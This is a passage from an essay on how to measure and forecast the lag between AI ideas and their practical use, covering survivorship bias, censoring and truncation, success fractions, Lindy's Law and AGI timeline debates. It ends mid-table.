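Lists of AI ideas can also leave out ideas that succeeded. When people look for examples of how long AI ideas take, they remember the ones with good stories, such as those that triumphed after decades of rejection. Bouchard and Brooks both used neural networks as their main example, though Brooks presented them as slower than usual. If long neglect helps make an idea famous, a list of famous ideas will contain too many long lags.

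Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then becomes influential. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for examples. They found that such papers were not exceptional and that delays varied continuously, with no sharp line between sleeping beauties and other papers. Many of the examples became important in a different discipline from the one they first appeared in, as Linnainmaa's thesis did.

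This supports people who cite long lags, because it suggests that backpropagation's years of obscurity were not an isolated case. But the study measures citations, not working technology. It also has its own survivorship problem, since a paper that nobody ever cites doesn't count as a sleeping beauty. Forecasters can't use it to estimate how likely a neglected idea is to be rediscovered.

Ideas that people adopt quickly have the opposite problem. They may look like routine improvements instead of breakthroughs because nobody had to fight for them. Dropout was used in AlexNet right away, but it rarely appears in arguments about how long AI ideas take. Other ideas stop being seen as AI once they succeed. In the 1970s, AI researchers organised knowledge into "frames", descriptions of types of things that could inherit properties from more general types. Object-oriented programming, which developed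 around the same time, works in much the same way and became a standard way to write software. In the *Communications of the ACM* article, the historian remembers learning about inheritance in his AI courses, not his programming courses. Someone listing AI's successes today could easily leave inheritance out.

Both effects make the average lag too long. Leaving out unfinished ideas makes it too short, so the errors partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

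### Ways to draw up the list

A forecaster can reduce these problems by choosing ideas by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out. Sherry and Thompson (2021) give a good example from computer science in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. They compared the courses at 20 leading universities to identify 11 areas of the subject, then took one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list, and kept all 113 families that a textbook treated as important and at least one research paper had addressed.

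About half of the algorithm families Sherry and Thompson studied had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously. A study of only a few famous algorithms would have missed this. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had, but their evidence came from a single kind of algorithm. Only 18% of the families had improved faster than hardware for problems with a thousand inputs, rising to 43% for problems with a billion inputs.

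Their rule works because it selects problems rather than solutions. Sorting belongs on the list whether or not anyone finds a faster way to do it. Using old textbooks also helps, because a topic only had to seem important in one decade to be included. But the list still misses any problem that no textbook covered, and Winston's book shows how much a leading author can leave out.

The list is also unsuitable for measuring lags in AI. It covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes the training of neural networks. It also counts an improvement as soon as somebody proves it on paper. A well-known method for multiplying matrices, published in 1990, qualifies even though Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of it or its successors, because it would be faster only for impractically large problems. A record of development lags would list that method as not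 yet in use.

The proceedings of an early conference avoid the filter of later textbooks, because nobody who chose the papers knew which approaches would be famous in 2026. A forecaster could take the first conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in 1980, list the main idea of every paper, fix the list, and only then find out what became of each idea. In such a forward cohort, the researcher starts from an early date and follows every idea on the list, whatever happens to it.

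From 1989, a sister conference on innovative applications accepted only systems already in use, so a list based on its papers would again consist of successes. But its papers show that companies were still putting expert systems to work after researchers had dropped the subject. Senator found the word "expert" in the titles of six of its 30 papers in 1989 and five of 16 in 1994, a period when expert systems no longer appeared in titles at the main research conference. The disappearance of an idea from research papers is therefore poor evidence that it failed in practice.

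Searching by title is also unreliable, so someone has to read the papers. Eight papers at the 1980 conference had "expert" in their titles, but others used the same techniques under different names. In 1983 the organisers classified 19 applications as expert systems, but only six had "expert" in the title.

Reading them would not solve the most awkward problem, which is that important ideas may appear outside AI conferences, as Linnainmaa's and Werbos's did. A researcher could track hundreds of ideas from AI conferences alone for 40 years and still miss backpropagation. Adding proceedings from statistics, control theory and numerical analysis would help, but it would also bring in many more ideas that never had anything to do with AI.

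Some papers will also describe ideas that are not new. When McDermott presented XCON at the 1980 conference, DEC was already using it. Dating the idea to 1980 would give it a lag of zero, so the forecaster still has to look up when each idea originated. To keep the comparison fair, the list should include only ideas that originated within a fixed period, such as the five years before the conference. This would exclude DENDRAL's basic approach, which dates from 1965.

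## Estimating lags when some ideas failed and others are unfinished

Medical researchers have already built a forward cohort. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) chose 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*. Each article clearly stated that its findings promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked how far each promised treatment or preventive measure had progressed by October 2002.

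| Stage reached by October 2002 | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one such trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| In extensive use | 1 | 1% |

After about twenty years, roughly a quarter of the promises had been tested in a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the comparison is fair. The true share may be slightly higher, because the researchers could count only published trials, and negative results often appear late or not at all (Ioannidis 2004, *Materializing research promises*).

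Two of the three researchers later worked with other colleagues in the opposite direction, starting from treatments that were already famous. *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Alexiou and colleagues, 2008) examined treatments from 1990 to 2004 for which at least one paper claiming a benefit had gathered 1,000 or more citations. For each treatment, it looked back for the first publication on making or isolating it, or the first patent if that came earlier. The median lag from then to the first highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. *The life cycle of translational research*, a cancer surgeon's blog post on Science-Based Medicine, quotes the study's method and results.

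The forward cohort is the relevant study for a scientist with a promising new finding. It puts the chance of a licensed treatment within about twenty years at 5%, but it gives no typical lag, because most of its findings had not led to one. The backward study shows how old today's famous treatments were when they became famous. It can't give a chance of success, because failed treatments could not get onto its list.

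People easily confuse the two results. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, reports in a single sentence that about a quarter of the promising articles had produced a trial within two decades and that the findings that do get through need a median of 24 years. A reader could conclude that the successes in the forward cohort took 24 years, which is impossible because the researchers followed that cohort for less than 24 years. The end points also differ, since many treatments reach a trial without ever producing a paper with 1,000 citations.

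Later research wholly or partly contradicted the claims for some treatments in the backward study. These treatments had a median lag of 44 years, compared with about 17 for the rest. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s claimed implausibly large benefits for them. A record of AI ideas that ends each lag with a celebrated demonstration can also include unreliable successes, as the doubtful speech-recognition result of 1994 shows.

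### Censoring and truncation

A record can misrepresent an unfinished idea or omit it, and statisticians have a name for each problem.

An idea is right-censored if it is in the data but has not yet arrived, so we know only its minimum lag. For instance, as of 2026, LeCun's 2022 research programme has a lag of at least four years.

Right truncation means that ideas that have not yet arrived are missing from the data. Someone who lists famous AI products in 2026 and traces each one back to its origin will not list an idea from 2015 that becomes a product in 2040. *A framework for leveraging machine learning tools to estimate personalized survival curves* (Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an autopsy study, which includes only people who die before it ends. In 2026, such a study of people born in 2000 would find that everyone in it had died by the age of 26, so it would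 underestimate how long people born in 2000 live.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the time between infection and symptoms. They usually learn about an infection only once the patient falls ill, so early in an outbreak the slow cases are missing and the delay looks too short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) warns that leaving censored cases out of an analysis has the same effect as truncation. This applies directly to AI, because a forecaster who compiles a forward cohort but averages only the finished lags loses the cohort's main advantage.

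A large sample does not remove the bias from leaving out failed and unfinished ideas. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* reports an average delay of 4.73 years between publication and first mention in a patent, across nearly a million medical papers published from 1990 to early 2019. But this average leaves out the great majority of papers, which no patent had mentioned, and it could include a paper from 2018 only if a patent mentioned it within about a year.

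### Why lags seem to shrink

A simple model shows how large the effect of truncation can be. Suppose that every idea eventually arrives, and that an idea that has not arrived always has the same chance of doing so in the coming year, however long it has already waited. Lags then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the true mean lag is *m* years, the share of ideas that arrive within *T* years is

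$$F(T) = 1 - e^{-T/m}$$

A forecaster who looks back after *T* years sees only these ideas. Their average lag comes from adding up the lags shorter than *T*, each weighted by its probability, and dividing by the share that has arrived:

$$\text{observed mean} = \frac{1}{F(T)} \int_0^T t\,\frac{e^{-t/m}}{m}\,dt = m - \frac{T}{e^{T/m} - 1}$$

The subtracted term is the error. It is close to zero when *T* is much longer than *m*, and it equals most of the true mean when *T* is short. The results below assume a true mean of 20 years and a forecaster who looks back in 2026.

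| Origin of the ideas | Years available | Share that has arrived | Observed mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 46 | 90% | 14.9 years |
| 2000 | 26 | 73% | 10.3 years |
| 2015 | 11 | 42% | 5.0 years |

The observed lag falls by two thirds, although development has not sped up. The newest group is also almost useless for estimating the true mean. The observed average for ideas from 2015 would be 4.5 years if the true mean were 10 years, and 5.2 years if it were 40. Under this model, that average cannot exceed 5.5 years, half the time available.

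Sorting ideas by the year they arrived, instead of the year they began, avoids truncation but brings in a different error. In a growing field, recent ideas outnumber old ones, so the successes of any given year include too many that arrived quickly. Charniga and colleagues call this dynamical bias and recommend following cases forward from their start dates to avoid it. If the number of new ideas has long grown at a rate *r*, the average lag among each year's arrivals in the exponential model is

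$$\frac{m}{1 + rm}$$

If the true mean lag is 20 years, the apparent mean is about 14 years when the number of ideas grows by 2% a year and 10 years when it grows by 5%. A field that starts to grow faster will therefore seem to have shorter lags, and AI research has expanded enormously.

A badly chosen list can also produce the opposite trend. Wissner-Gross dated the algorithms in his six cases to between 1983 and 1992, while the advances ran from 1994 to 2015, so the later advances were almost bound to have longer lags. In order of arrival, the lags are 10, 14, 17, 20, 25 and 23 years, which makes AI development appear to have slowed down.

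Such trends can look convincing even when they come mostly from gaps in the data. A widely reported study in *Nature*, based on millions of observations, found that patents had become less disruptive, meaning less likely to replace the work they built on. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, calculate that 88% of the decline between 1980 and 2010 arose because the data left out all citations to patents from before 1976. Older patents were missing more of their citations, which made them look more disruptive.

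### Are AI lags really getting shorter?

The claim that AI lags are shrinking often comes up in informal arguments, such as those of Byrnes and Brooks's reader. Two well-known cases seem to support it. Backpropagation took 26 years to go from the 1986 *Nature* paper to AlexNet in 2012, while the transformer took five years to go from publication in 2017 to ChatGPT in 2022.

Two lags are weak evidence of a trend, even if they differ greatly. If lags had always followed the exponential model with a mean of 20 years, 22% of ideas would arrive within five years and 27% would take 26 years or more, so both outcomes would be common.

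The comparison also uses different kinds of endpoint, since AlexNet was a laboratory result and ChatGPT a product. Measuring both ideas to ChatGPT widens the gap, with lags of 36 years for backpropagation and five for the transformer. But ChatGPT depends on both ideas, so the 31-year gap is just the time between 1986 and 2017. When two ideas are measured to the same product, the newer one always has the shorter lag. If the endpoint is first commercial use, backpropagation took six years from 1986 to reach fraud detection. The transformer was in commercial use before ChatGPT, so its lag is less than five years, and most of the difference disappears.

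There is still a good case that development has sped up. Truncation makes the transformer a biased choice of example, but it was still a new network design that reached a mass audience in five years. The reasons for its speed are also clear. AlexNet could not be built until faster chips and a large collection of labelled pictures were available. By 2017, the fast chips and the web text already existed, and a company could release a product to millions of people at once over the internet.

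The medical cohort suggests another possible cause. When at least one of an article's authors worked in industry, its finding reached clinical testing about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies now do much of the leading AI research, and they have their own computers, engineers and customers. An idea that starts in such a company may not spend years in a thesis, as Linnainmaa's method did. But the medical figure doesn't prove that company involvement speeds up development, because companies may have joined the projects closest to a usable treatment.

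Lags in other fields have sometimes shortened and sometimes barely changed. Morris and colleagues cite research showing that drug approval in Japan became faster after the government changed its policy to speed it up. They also list estimates of the time from academic research to a commercial product, which were 7.2 years for 1953–1973 and 7 years for 1975–1985. A real speed-up in AI is therefore plausible, particularly in the stages that depend on computing power and distribution. It is less clear that researchers now recognise neglected ideas any sooner.

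A fair test would compare the share of each cohort that comes into use within the same number of years:

1. List the ideas from two or more periods by the same rule, including those that came to nothing.
2. Choose a fixed window, such as ten years from each idea's origin.
3. Use only periods for which the whole window has already passed.
4. Compare the shares of ideas that arrived within the window, with the same criterion for arrival.

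In the exponential model with a mean of 20 years, 39% of ideas arrive within ten years, whether they date from 1980, 2000 or 2015. If the mean had fallen to 10 years, the share would be 63%. A forecaster who runs the test in 2026 with a ten-year window can include ideas up to 2016, which narrowly excludes the transformer. A five-year window would include ideas up to 2021, but it would show only whether ideas that arrive within five years had become more common.

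A larger share of arrivals could also mean that more ideas succeed, without the successful ones arriving any sooner. The forecaster can tell these explanations apart only by dropping the assumption that every idea eventually arrives.

### Adding the chance of failure

Let *p* be the success fraction, and let *F*(*t*) now be the share of the successful ideas that arrive within *t* years. The chance that a new idea arrives within *t* years is then

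$$P(\text{arrival by } t) = p \times F(t)$$

Suppose that 20% of ideas ever succeed and that the median lag of the successes is 20 years. Half of the successes arrive within 20 years, so a new idea has a 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, chance of succeeding in that time. A forecaster who had studied only successes would have estimated 50%.

The same numbers give the prospects of an idea that has already waited. Out of 100 such ideas, 20 will succeed at some point, and 10 of those will have arrived after 20 years. That leaves 90 ideas, of which 10 will still succeed, so an idea that has not succeeded after 20 years has an 11% chance of ever doing so. In general,

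$$P(\text{ever arrives} \mid \text{not yet arrived at } t) = \frac{p\,(1 - F(t))}{1 - p\,F(t)}$$

The results for 20 years depend only on the success fraction and the median lag. Results for longer waits also depend on the shape of the lag distribution, and the following figures are calculated assuming that successful ideas have exponentially distributed lags.

| Years already waited | Chance of ever arriving | Chance of arriving in the next 20 years |
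|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 11% | 6% |
| 40 | 6% | 3% |
| 60 | 3% | 2% |

Waiting therefore rules out the short lags and also makes it more likely that the idea will never arrive. But the calculation uses only the idea's age. In 1969, when Minsky and Papert published their criticism, neural networks were 26 years old, and their chance of arriving under the model would have been 9%. Someone who knew that slow computers were holding neural networks back, and that computers were improving quickly, would have had reason to estimate a higher chance.

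Some ideas fail because nobody develops them, so a low success fraction does not mean that most ideas are bad. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested on animals. The treatments that went on to human tests had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. If researchers choose which AI ideas to pursue just as arbitrarily, some apparent failures are worth re-examining.

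Both parts of the formula must refer to the same kinds of event, so the two medical studies cannot supply one part each. A median lag of 24 years implies that about 45% of successes arrive within 21 years, roughly the average time the researchers followed the forward cohort. Dividing the 27% of promises that had reached a trial by 45% gives a success fraction of 59%. Using the 5% that had become licensed treatments gives 11%, and using the 1% in extensive use gives 2%. None of these results means much, because the 24-year lag ends with a famous paper rather than a trial, a licence or extensive use.

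Weber measured both quantities for the same articles. He counted a medical article as reaching people if a chain of citations led from it to an article purely about humans. Of the articles purely about cells and molecules, 38% reached people, after an average of 8.7 years. Of those purely about animals, 20% did, after an average of 10.4 years. These citation chains are a very loose measure of usefulness, and the averages still leave out articles that had not reached people by the end of 2010. But anyone compiling a record of AI ideas could likewise report the share and the average lag separately.

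### Estimating the success fraction and the lags

The standard way to include unfinished cases is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each idea for as long as somebody has been able to observe it. Take five imaginary ideas. Three arrived, after 5, 10 and 20 years, and two are unfinished, after 8 and 30 years. The method works out the share still waiting at each arrival:

1. At 5 years, one of the five ideas arrives, so 80% are still waiting.
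2. At 8 years, one idea leaves the calculation, because nobody can know yet what will happen to it next.
3. At 10 years, one of the remaining three arrives. The share still waiting falls by a third, to 53%.
4. At 20 years, one of the remaining two arrives, and the share halves to 27%.

The estimated chance of arrival within 20 years is therefore 73%. The median lag is 20 years for all the ideas, but 10 years for the three finished ones alone. Counting the 8-year-old idea as a failure would lower the estimated chance to 60%, which is too pessimistic because that idea still has 12 of the 20 years left.

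The method can fail to produce a median, which is itself informative. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, applied it to 367 treatments that researchers had tested on animals. Fewer than half had reached any human study, so there was no overall median. Among the treatments that reached each stage, the median lag from the first animal study was 5 years to a human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to official approval. The abstract gives these three figures but does not include the caveat that they cover only successes. The 10-year figure is based on 14 approved treatments, and its confidence interval starts at 4 years and has no upper limit.

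Ineichen and colleagues estimated success rates using only the 281 treatments first studied in animals at least ten years earlier. Of these, 50% had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. Including the younger treatments lowers these shares to 45%, 36% and 4%. Ten years is still too short to know which treatments will fail, since the slowest approval took 34 years.

Kaplan–Meier estimates also assume that whether we lose track of an idea is unrelated to its chance of success. This is often true when a study ends in a certain year, but it is much less likely to be true for the history of AI, because historians tend to lose track of ideas that are making little progress. The method would treat the lost ideas as if they were as likely to succeed as those still being tracked, and so overestimate the fraction that succeed. Some failures never enter the record. Criscuolo,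 writing about patents, notes that a data set of published papers may leave out those that were rejected or abandoned.

Even with perfect records, we cannot estimate the success fraction and the lag separately until enough time has passed. The following three descriptions of a field, all with exponential lags, predict almost the same results for its first ten years.

| Success fraction | Median lag of successes | Arrived within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
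|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 years | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 20% | 20 years | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 100% | 115 years | 6% | 11% | 21% |

Only one idea in ten ever arrives in the top row, compared with all of them in the bottom row. With 100 ideas, a measured share of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so 20 years of records would not be enough to distinguish these fields. The difference would begin to show after 40 years.

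Forecasters can check whether successes become rarer as a group of ideas ages. In the forward cohort of 2003, a promise that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later. That resembles the top row, where few ideas succeed and those that do have fairly short lags. But neural networks became widely accepted among computer-vision researchers 69 years after the first computational neurons, so forecasters who apply a medical rule of thumb to AI may dismiss ideas too early.

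Another option is to count an earlier milestone as success. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies*, a plan for a forward study, counts approval as success but also accepts a mid-stage clinical trial if approval has not yet come. The AI equivalent would be to accept a strong laboratory demonstration in place of a product. This gives an answer sooner, but the success fraction will overstate how many ideas become products. In the 2003 cohort, 27 promises reached a randomised trial and only five became licensed treatments.

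Researchers can also measure how quickly an idea is spreading while it is still being adopted. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science* describes how Balas and Boren did this for nine areas of medicine. Use of the recommended practices rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, half of clinical practice would follow a finding 15.6 years after its publication. This method can include practices that have not reached the halfway mark, but it assumes that they will keep spreading at the same pace.

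AI has far fewer usable cases than medicine, and a forecaster must first decide how to treat abandoned approaches such as expert systems. If two ideas out of ten have succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success fraction runs from about 3% to 56%. Even if the median lag among successful ideas were known to be exactly 20 years, the chance that a new idea succeeds within 20 years could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. For the medical cohort, with five licensed treatments out of 101, the interval for the success fraction is still about 2% to 11%.

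Testing whether lags have shortened takes even more data. Suppose 20% of ideas eventually succeed, and the mean lag of those successes falls from 20 years to 10. The share of all ideas that succeed within ten years would then rise only from about 8% to 13%. A forecaster would need roughly 630 ideas in each cohort to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level.

These calculations also assume that ideas are independent, but AI ideas often succeed or stall for the same reasons. Many neural-network methods had to wait for the same graphics processors, so ten methods delayed together provide little more evidence about typical lags than one would. This dependence widens all of the ranges above, and it also matters for forecasts about a field that pursues many ideas at once.

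## Using a measured lag to forecast AGI

Even a perfect record of past lags would not give a date for AGI, because the forecaster still has to decide which wait the record describes. Anyone who thinks that AGI needs a new idea has three waiting times to consider:

- the wait from today until somebody has the idea
- the lag from the idea's first paper to AGI
- the lag from its first impressive result to AGI

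The lag from an idea's first paper includes the lag from its first impressive result, so adding the two would count the same years twice. For backpropagation, with AlexNet standing in for AGI, the lags are 42 years from the 1970 thesis and 26 years from the 1986 experiments. Which lag to use in a forecast depends on whether the idea has already produced an impressive result.

| State of the idea today | Years until AGI |
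|---|---|
| Nobody has had it | Wait for the idea, plus lag from first paper |
| It exists, but has impressed nobody | Lag from first paper, minus the idea's age |
| It has produced an impressive result | Lag from that result, minus the years since |

### What Byrnes and Bouchard disagreed about

Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and Bouchard in their forum exchange came from measuring different intervals. On 17 October 2025, Byrnes responded to the claim about seven years from conception to AGI by suggesting roughly even odds, since some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more. Four days later, he accepted that a line of research takes far more than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at essentially everything. But he disputed that it takes that long from the *last* obscure paper, after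 which the results are too impressive to ignore.

The two agreed that the lag, as literally worded in the post, is probably long. That doesn't help a forecaster much because, as Byrnes also pointed out, somebody may have had the needed idea ten or more years ago. Many alternatives to language models have been in development for years or decades, and few people have heard of them because they don't yet do anything impressive. His example, the seven years from the first GPT model to GPT-5, fits the shorter interval, because researchers had already been publishing papers on neural networks for decades by 2018.

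Byrnes guessed that the time from the first impressive result to superintelligence would be zero to two years, if "impressive" means using language and solving problems that today's language models can't. Sudden progress has some precedent. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, gwern recalls that people thought a Go program might beat a professional in a few years, and within months programs were far better than any human. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Backpropagation took 26 years to get from its first impressive results to AlexNet, and 14 years after AlexNet there is still no AGI by Bouchard's standard. Early versions of a new method may also work badly, and researchers may combine them with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Byrnes could reply that neural networks as people use them now are not on the path to AGI,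 so their history doesn't count, but then no historical case would support his guess.

Besides intuition, Bouchard gave two reasons for expecting a long lag, one of which was lack of funding. Sutton has said that fundamental AI research is hard to fund, and Bouchard thought that whoever wrote the crucial paper, if it exists, was probably now working on a chatbot for a McDonald's drive-through. Lack of funding is a good reason to expect a long period of obscurity, but a much weaker reason to expect a long wait after an impressive result, when investors would presumably be eager to pay.

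The other reason was the research plans that LeCun and Sutton published in 2022. Bouchard thought these plans were a much better comparison than language models. He expected the lags to be even longer than the two men's estimates imply, because AI researchers have often been too optimistic. For example, Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would take over radiology within five years.

Byrnes answered that researchers also err in the other direction. Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later. Sutton's estimate of a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely. Even if only one in ten such successes led quickly to a working system, the chance would be 2.5%, or 25 times Bouchard's upper limit of 0.1%. Bouchard reasonably advises against taking such numbers literally,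 but then they can't support a figure as low as 0.1% either.

2022 is also an awkward start date, because both men based their plans on research they had been doing for decades, so the first papers are much older. Byrnes objected that the relevant lag had not yet begun, because nobody, including Bouchard, was treating LeCun's plan as a sign that AGI was close. Bouchard correctly replied that when to start preparing for AGI is a separate question from how long it takes to build. But the objection still matters for forecasting, because an impressive result may give little warning even if the lag counted from a plan is long.

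Byrnes wrote that he would not have bothered to reply if Bouchard had put the chance below 20% instead of below 0.1%. Most of the evidence they exchanged is compatible with any probability between those two figures.

### Alexander's estimate of the wait for the idea

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how long the new idea itself would take to arrive. He argued that AGI might not be far off even if it requires a new paradigm. No advance had matched the transformer in the nine years since it appeared, so he gave the next one of that size a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dated to 2010, he gave a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance of arriving within about five.

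He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will tend to last about as long again. The version that reproduces his figures is due to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose we are at a random moment in the gap between two advances:

1. There is a 50% chance that we are in the second half of the gap. The remaining wait is then no longer than the time already elapsed, which is nine years.
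2. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter. The remaining wait is then at most a third of the elapsed time, or three years.
3. There is also a 25% chance that we are in the first quarter. The remaining wait is then at least three times the elapsed time, or 27 years.

In general, if *a* years have passed since the last advance, the chance that the next one comes within *x* years is

$$P(\text{wait} \le x) = \frac{x}{a + x}$$

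Alexander called Lindy's Law a useful upper bound, because AI has more researchers than ever and AI systems may soon speed up the research. Those may be good reasons to expect a shorter wait, but the rule itself gives a 25% chance of waiting 27 years or more.

The results depend entirely on the date of the last advance, which brings back the problem of origin dates.

| Last comparable advance | Years elapsed by 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 75% chance within |
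|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT model, 2018 | 8 | 2.7 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 4.7 years | 14 years | 42 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Early version of the transformer, 1991, according to Schmidhuber | 35 | 11.7 years | 35 years | 105 years |
| Backpropagation experiments, 1986 | 40 | 13.3 years | 40 years | 120 years |
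| Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | 56 | 18.7 years | 56 years | 168 years |

If Schmidhuber's claim about 1991 is right, the median forecast for the next advance of this size moves from 2035 to 2061. But a dispute about credit for a past advance is unlikely to delay a future one by 26 years.

The forecast depends just as much on the year it is made. Alexander's list of landmarks has a long gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1989, 22 years into the gap, the rule would have given a median date of 2011, only a year off. In 2009, a year before deep learning, it would have given 2051.

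Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains that someone who arrives at a random moment has an even chance of being in the second half of a gap only if they don't know how old the gap is. Once they know, the forecast depends on how long such gaps usually last, and the random-moment argument gives no information about that. If all gaps lasted exactly ten years, anyone who knew that nine had passed would expect the next advance in one year, not nine. The rule gives the right answer only if half of the gaps that reach *a* years go on to last at least 2*a*, whatever the value of *a*.

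Caves therefore recommends the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. He illustrates what it can miss with the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming they had the same chance each year as every other team would have given 26%, and they won in 2005.

Whether AI breakthroughs have a time scale is debatable. The gaps between the landmarks after 2010 on Alexander's list are seven, five and two years, while the gap just before them is 43 years. Someone who sees no pattern in these numbers can reasonably use the rule to express ignorance, but shouldn't treat its output as evidence about AI.

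The gap may also have ended already. In 2018 very few people would have called the 2017 transformer paper an AI landmark, and an equally important paper from 2023 could be overlooked today. Alexander's calculation counts only recognised advances, so it is subject to the same truncation that makes recent lags look short.

### A gap between breakthroughs is not a development lag

Even if the median of nine years were right, it would estimate the wait for the new idea, not for AGI. It measures the time from one breakthrough to the next, so it gives no information about how long the next one will take to develop. The rule would give the same answer whether every breakthrough became a product immediately or after fifty years.

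A forecaster has to add the development lag separately. Doing so greatly lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2032, even if a single new idea is certain to be enough.

| Development lag after the idea | Latest year for the idea | Chance of AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 40% |
| 3 years | 2029 | 25% |
| 5 years, as from the transformer to ChatGPT | 2027 | 10% |
| More than 6 years | Before 2026 | 0%, unless the idea already exists |

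Alexander expected this lag to be short because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the computers they need for that. He argued that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. His conclusion that AGI could still arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s depends on this argument at least as much as on Lindy's Law.

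The forecast also depends on how much of today's technology AGI would keep. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. If he is right, a new idea would replace only part of the existing system, and engineers could reuse the rest. He notes that LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning without language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks deep learning will have to be combined with something else. Replacing more of the system would probably take longer. If AGI needs two new ideas, the forecaster also has to allow for both.

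### Many ideas at once

A record of lags describes one idea at a time, whereas AI researchers pursue many ideas, and AGI needs only one of the routes to succeed. Suppose that there are ten candidates, each with a 10% chance of success within 20 years, as in the earlier example of a single new idea. If the candidates are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

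$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} = 65\%$$

A forecaster who follows a single typical idea will therefore be far too pessimistic about the field. The difference is also large over short periods. With exponential lags, each of the ten ideas has a 4% chance of arriving within seven years, but there is a 36% chance that at least one of them will.

This calculation is only as reliable as the 10% figure. The records discussed so far count something like a licensed drug or a program that checks orders as a success, and very few ideas that succeed in that sense could lead to AGI. If each candidate independently has a 1% chance, ten candidates have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred have about a 63% chance. Nobody knows how many serious candidates there are. Bouchard listed several, including LeCun's and Sutton's plans and a software copy of a human brain, and said that all of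 them might be wrong.

The assumption of independence is the other weak point. Lo and Siah write in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects* that independence "rarely holds in practice", because drugs that work in similar ways tend to succeed or fail together. AI ideas can share obstacles other than slow chips. They may all need a kind of data that nobody has collected, or rely on the same mistaken assumption about intelligence.

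Suppose that none of the ten ideas can succeed unless a shared obstacle disappears within the 20 years. The table covers different chances of the obstacle disappearing, while each idea's overall chance of success stays at 10%.

| Chance that the obstacle disappears | Each idea's chance if it does | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shared obstacle) | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
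| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

The average number of successes is one in every row, but a serious shared obstacle bunches the successes together, so that there are usually none and occasionally several. For example, if the obstacle has a 50% chance of disappearing, the chance of three or more successes is 16%, compared with 7% when the ideas are independent. Lo and Siah find the same pattern in drug development, where correlation makes extreme numbers of successes more common.

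No one knows how strongly AI ideas depend on one another, and the history of single ideas can't show it. Lo and Siah found no historical estimates even for drugs, so they assumed a correlation of 0.20, which they considered fairly cautious. Even this modest correlation between the outcomes of the ten ideas in this example would reduce the forecast from 65% to about 34%.

### Does a lag belong to the idea or to its era?

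Computing power is the most plausible shared obstacle in the history of neural networks. According to gwern, it determined when deep learning arrived, and good ideas were never scarce. Introducing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because no networks were large enough to benefit from it.

If that is right, the 42 years between Linnainmaa's thesis and AlexNet are mostly a fact about computers. Let *D* be the number of years that an idea needs for development when nothing else is missing, and let *C* be the year when computers become powerful enough. The end date is then whichever comes later:

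$$E = \max(O + D,\; C)$$

Suppose that computers became powerful enough in 2012 and that development takes five years.

| Origin date | End date | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2012 | 62 years |
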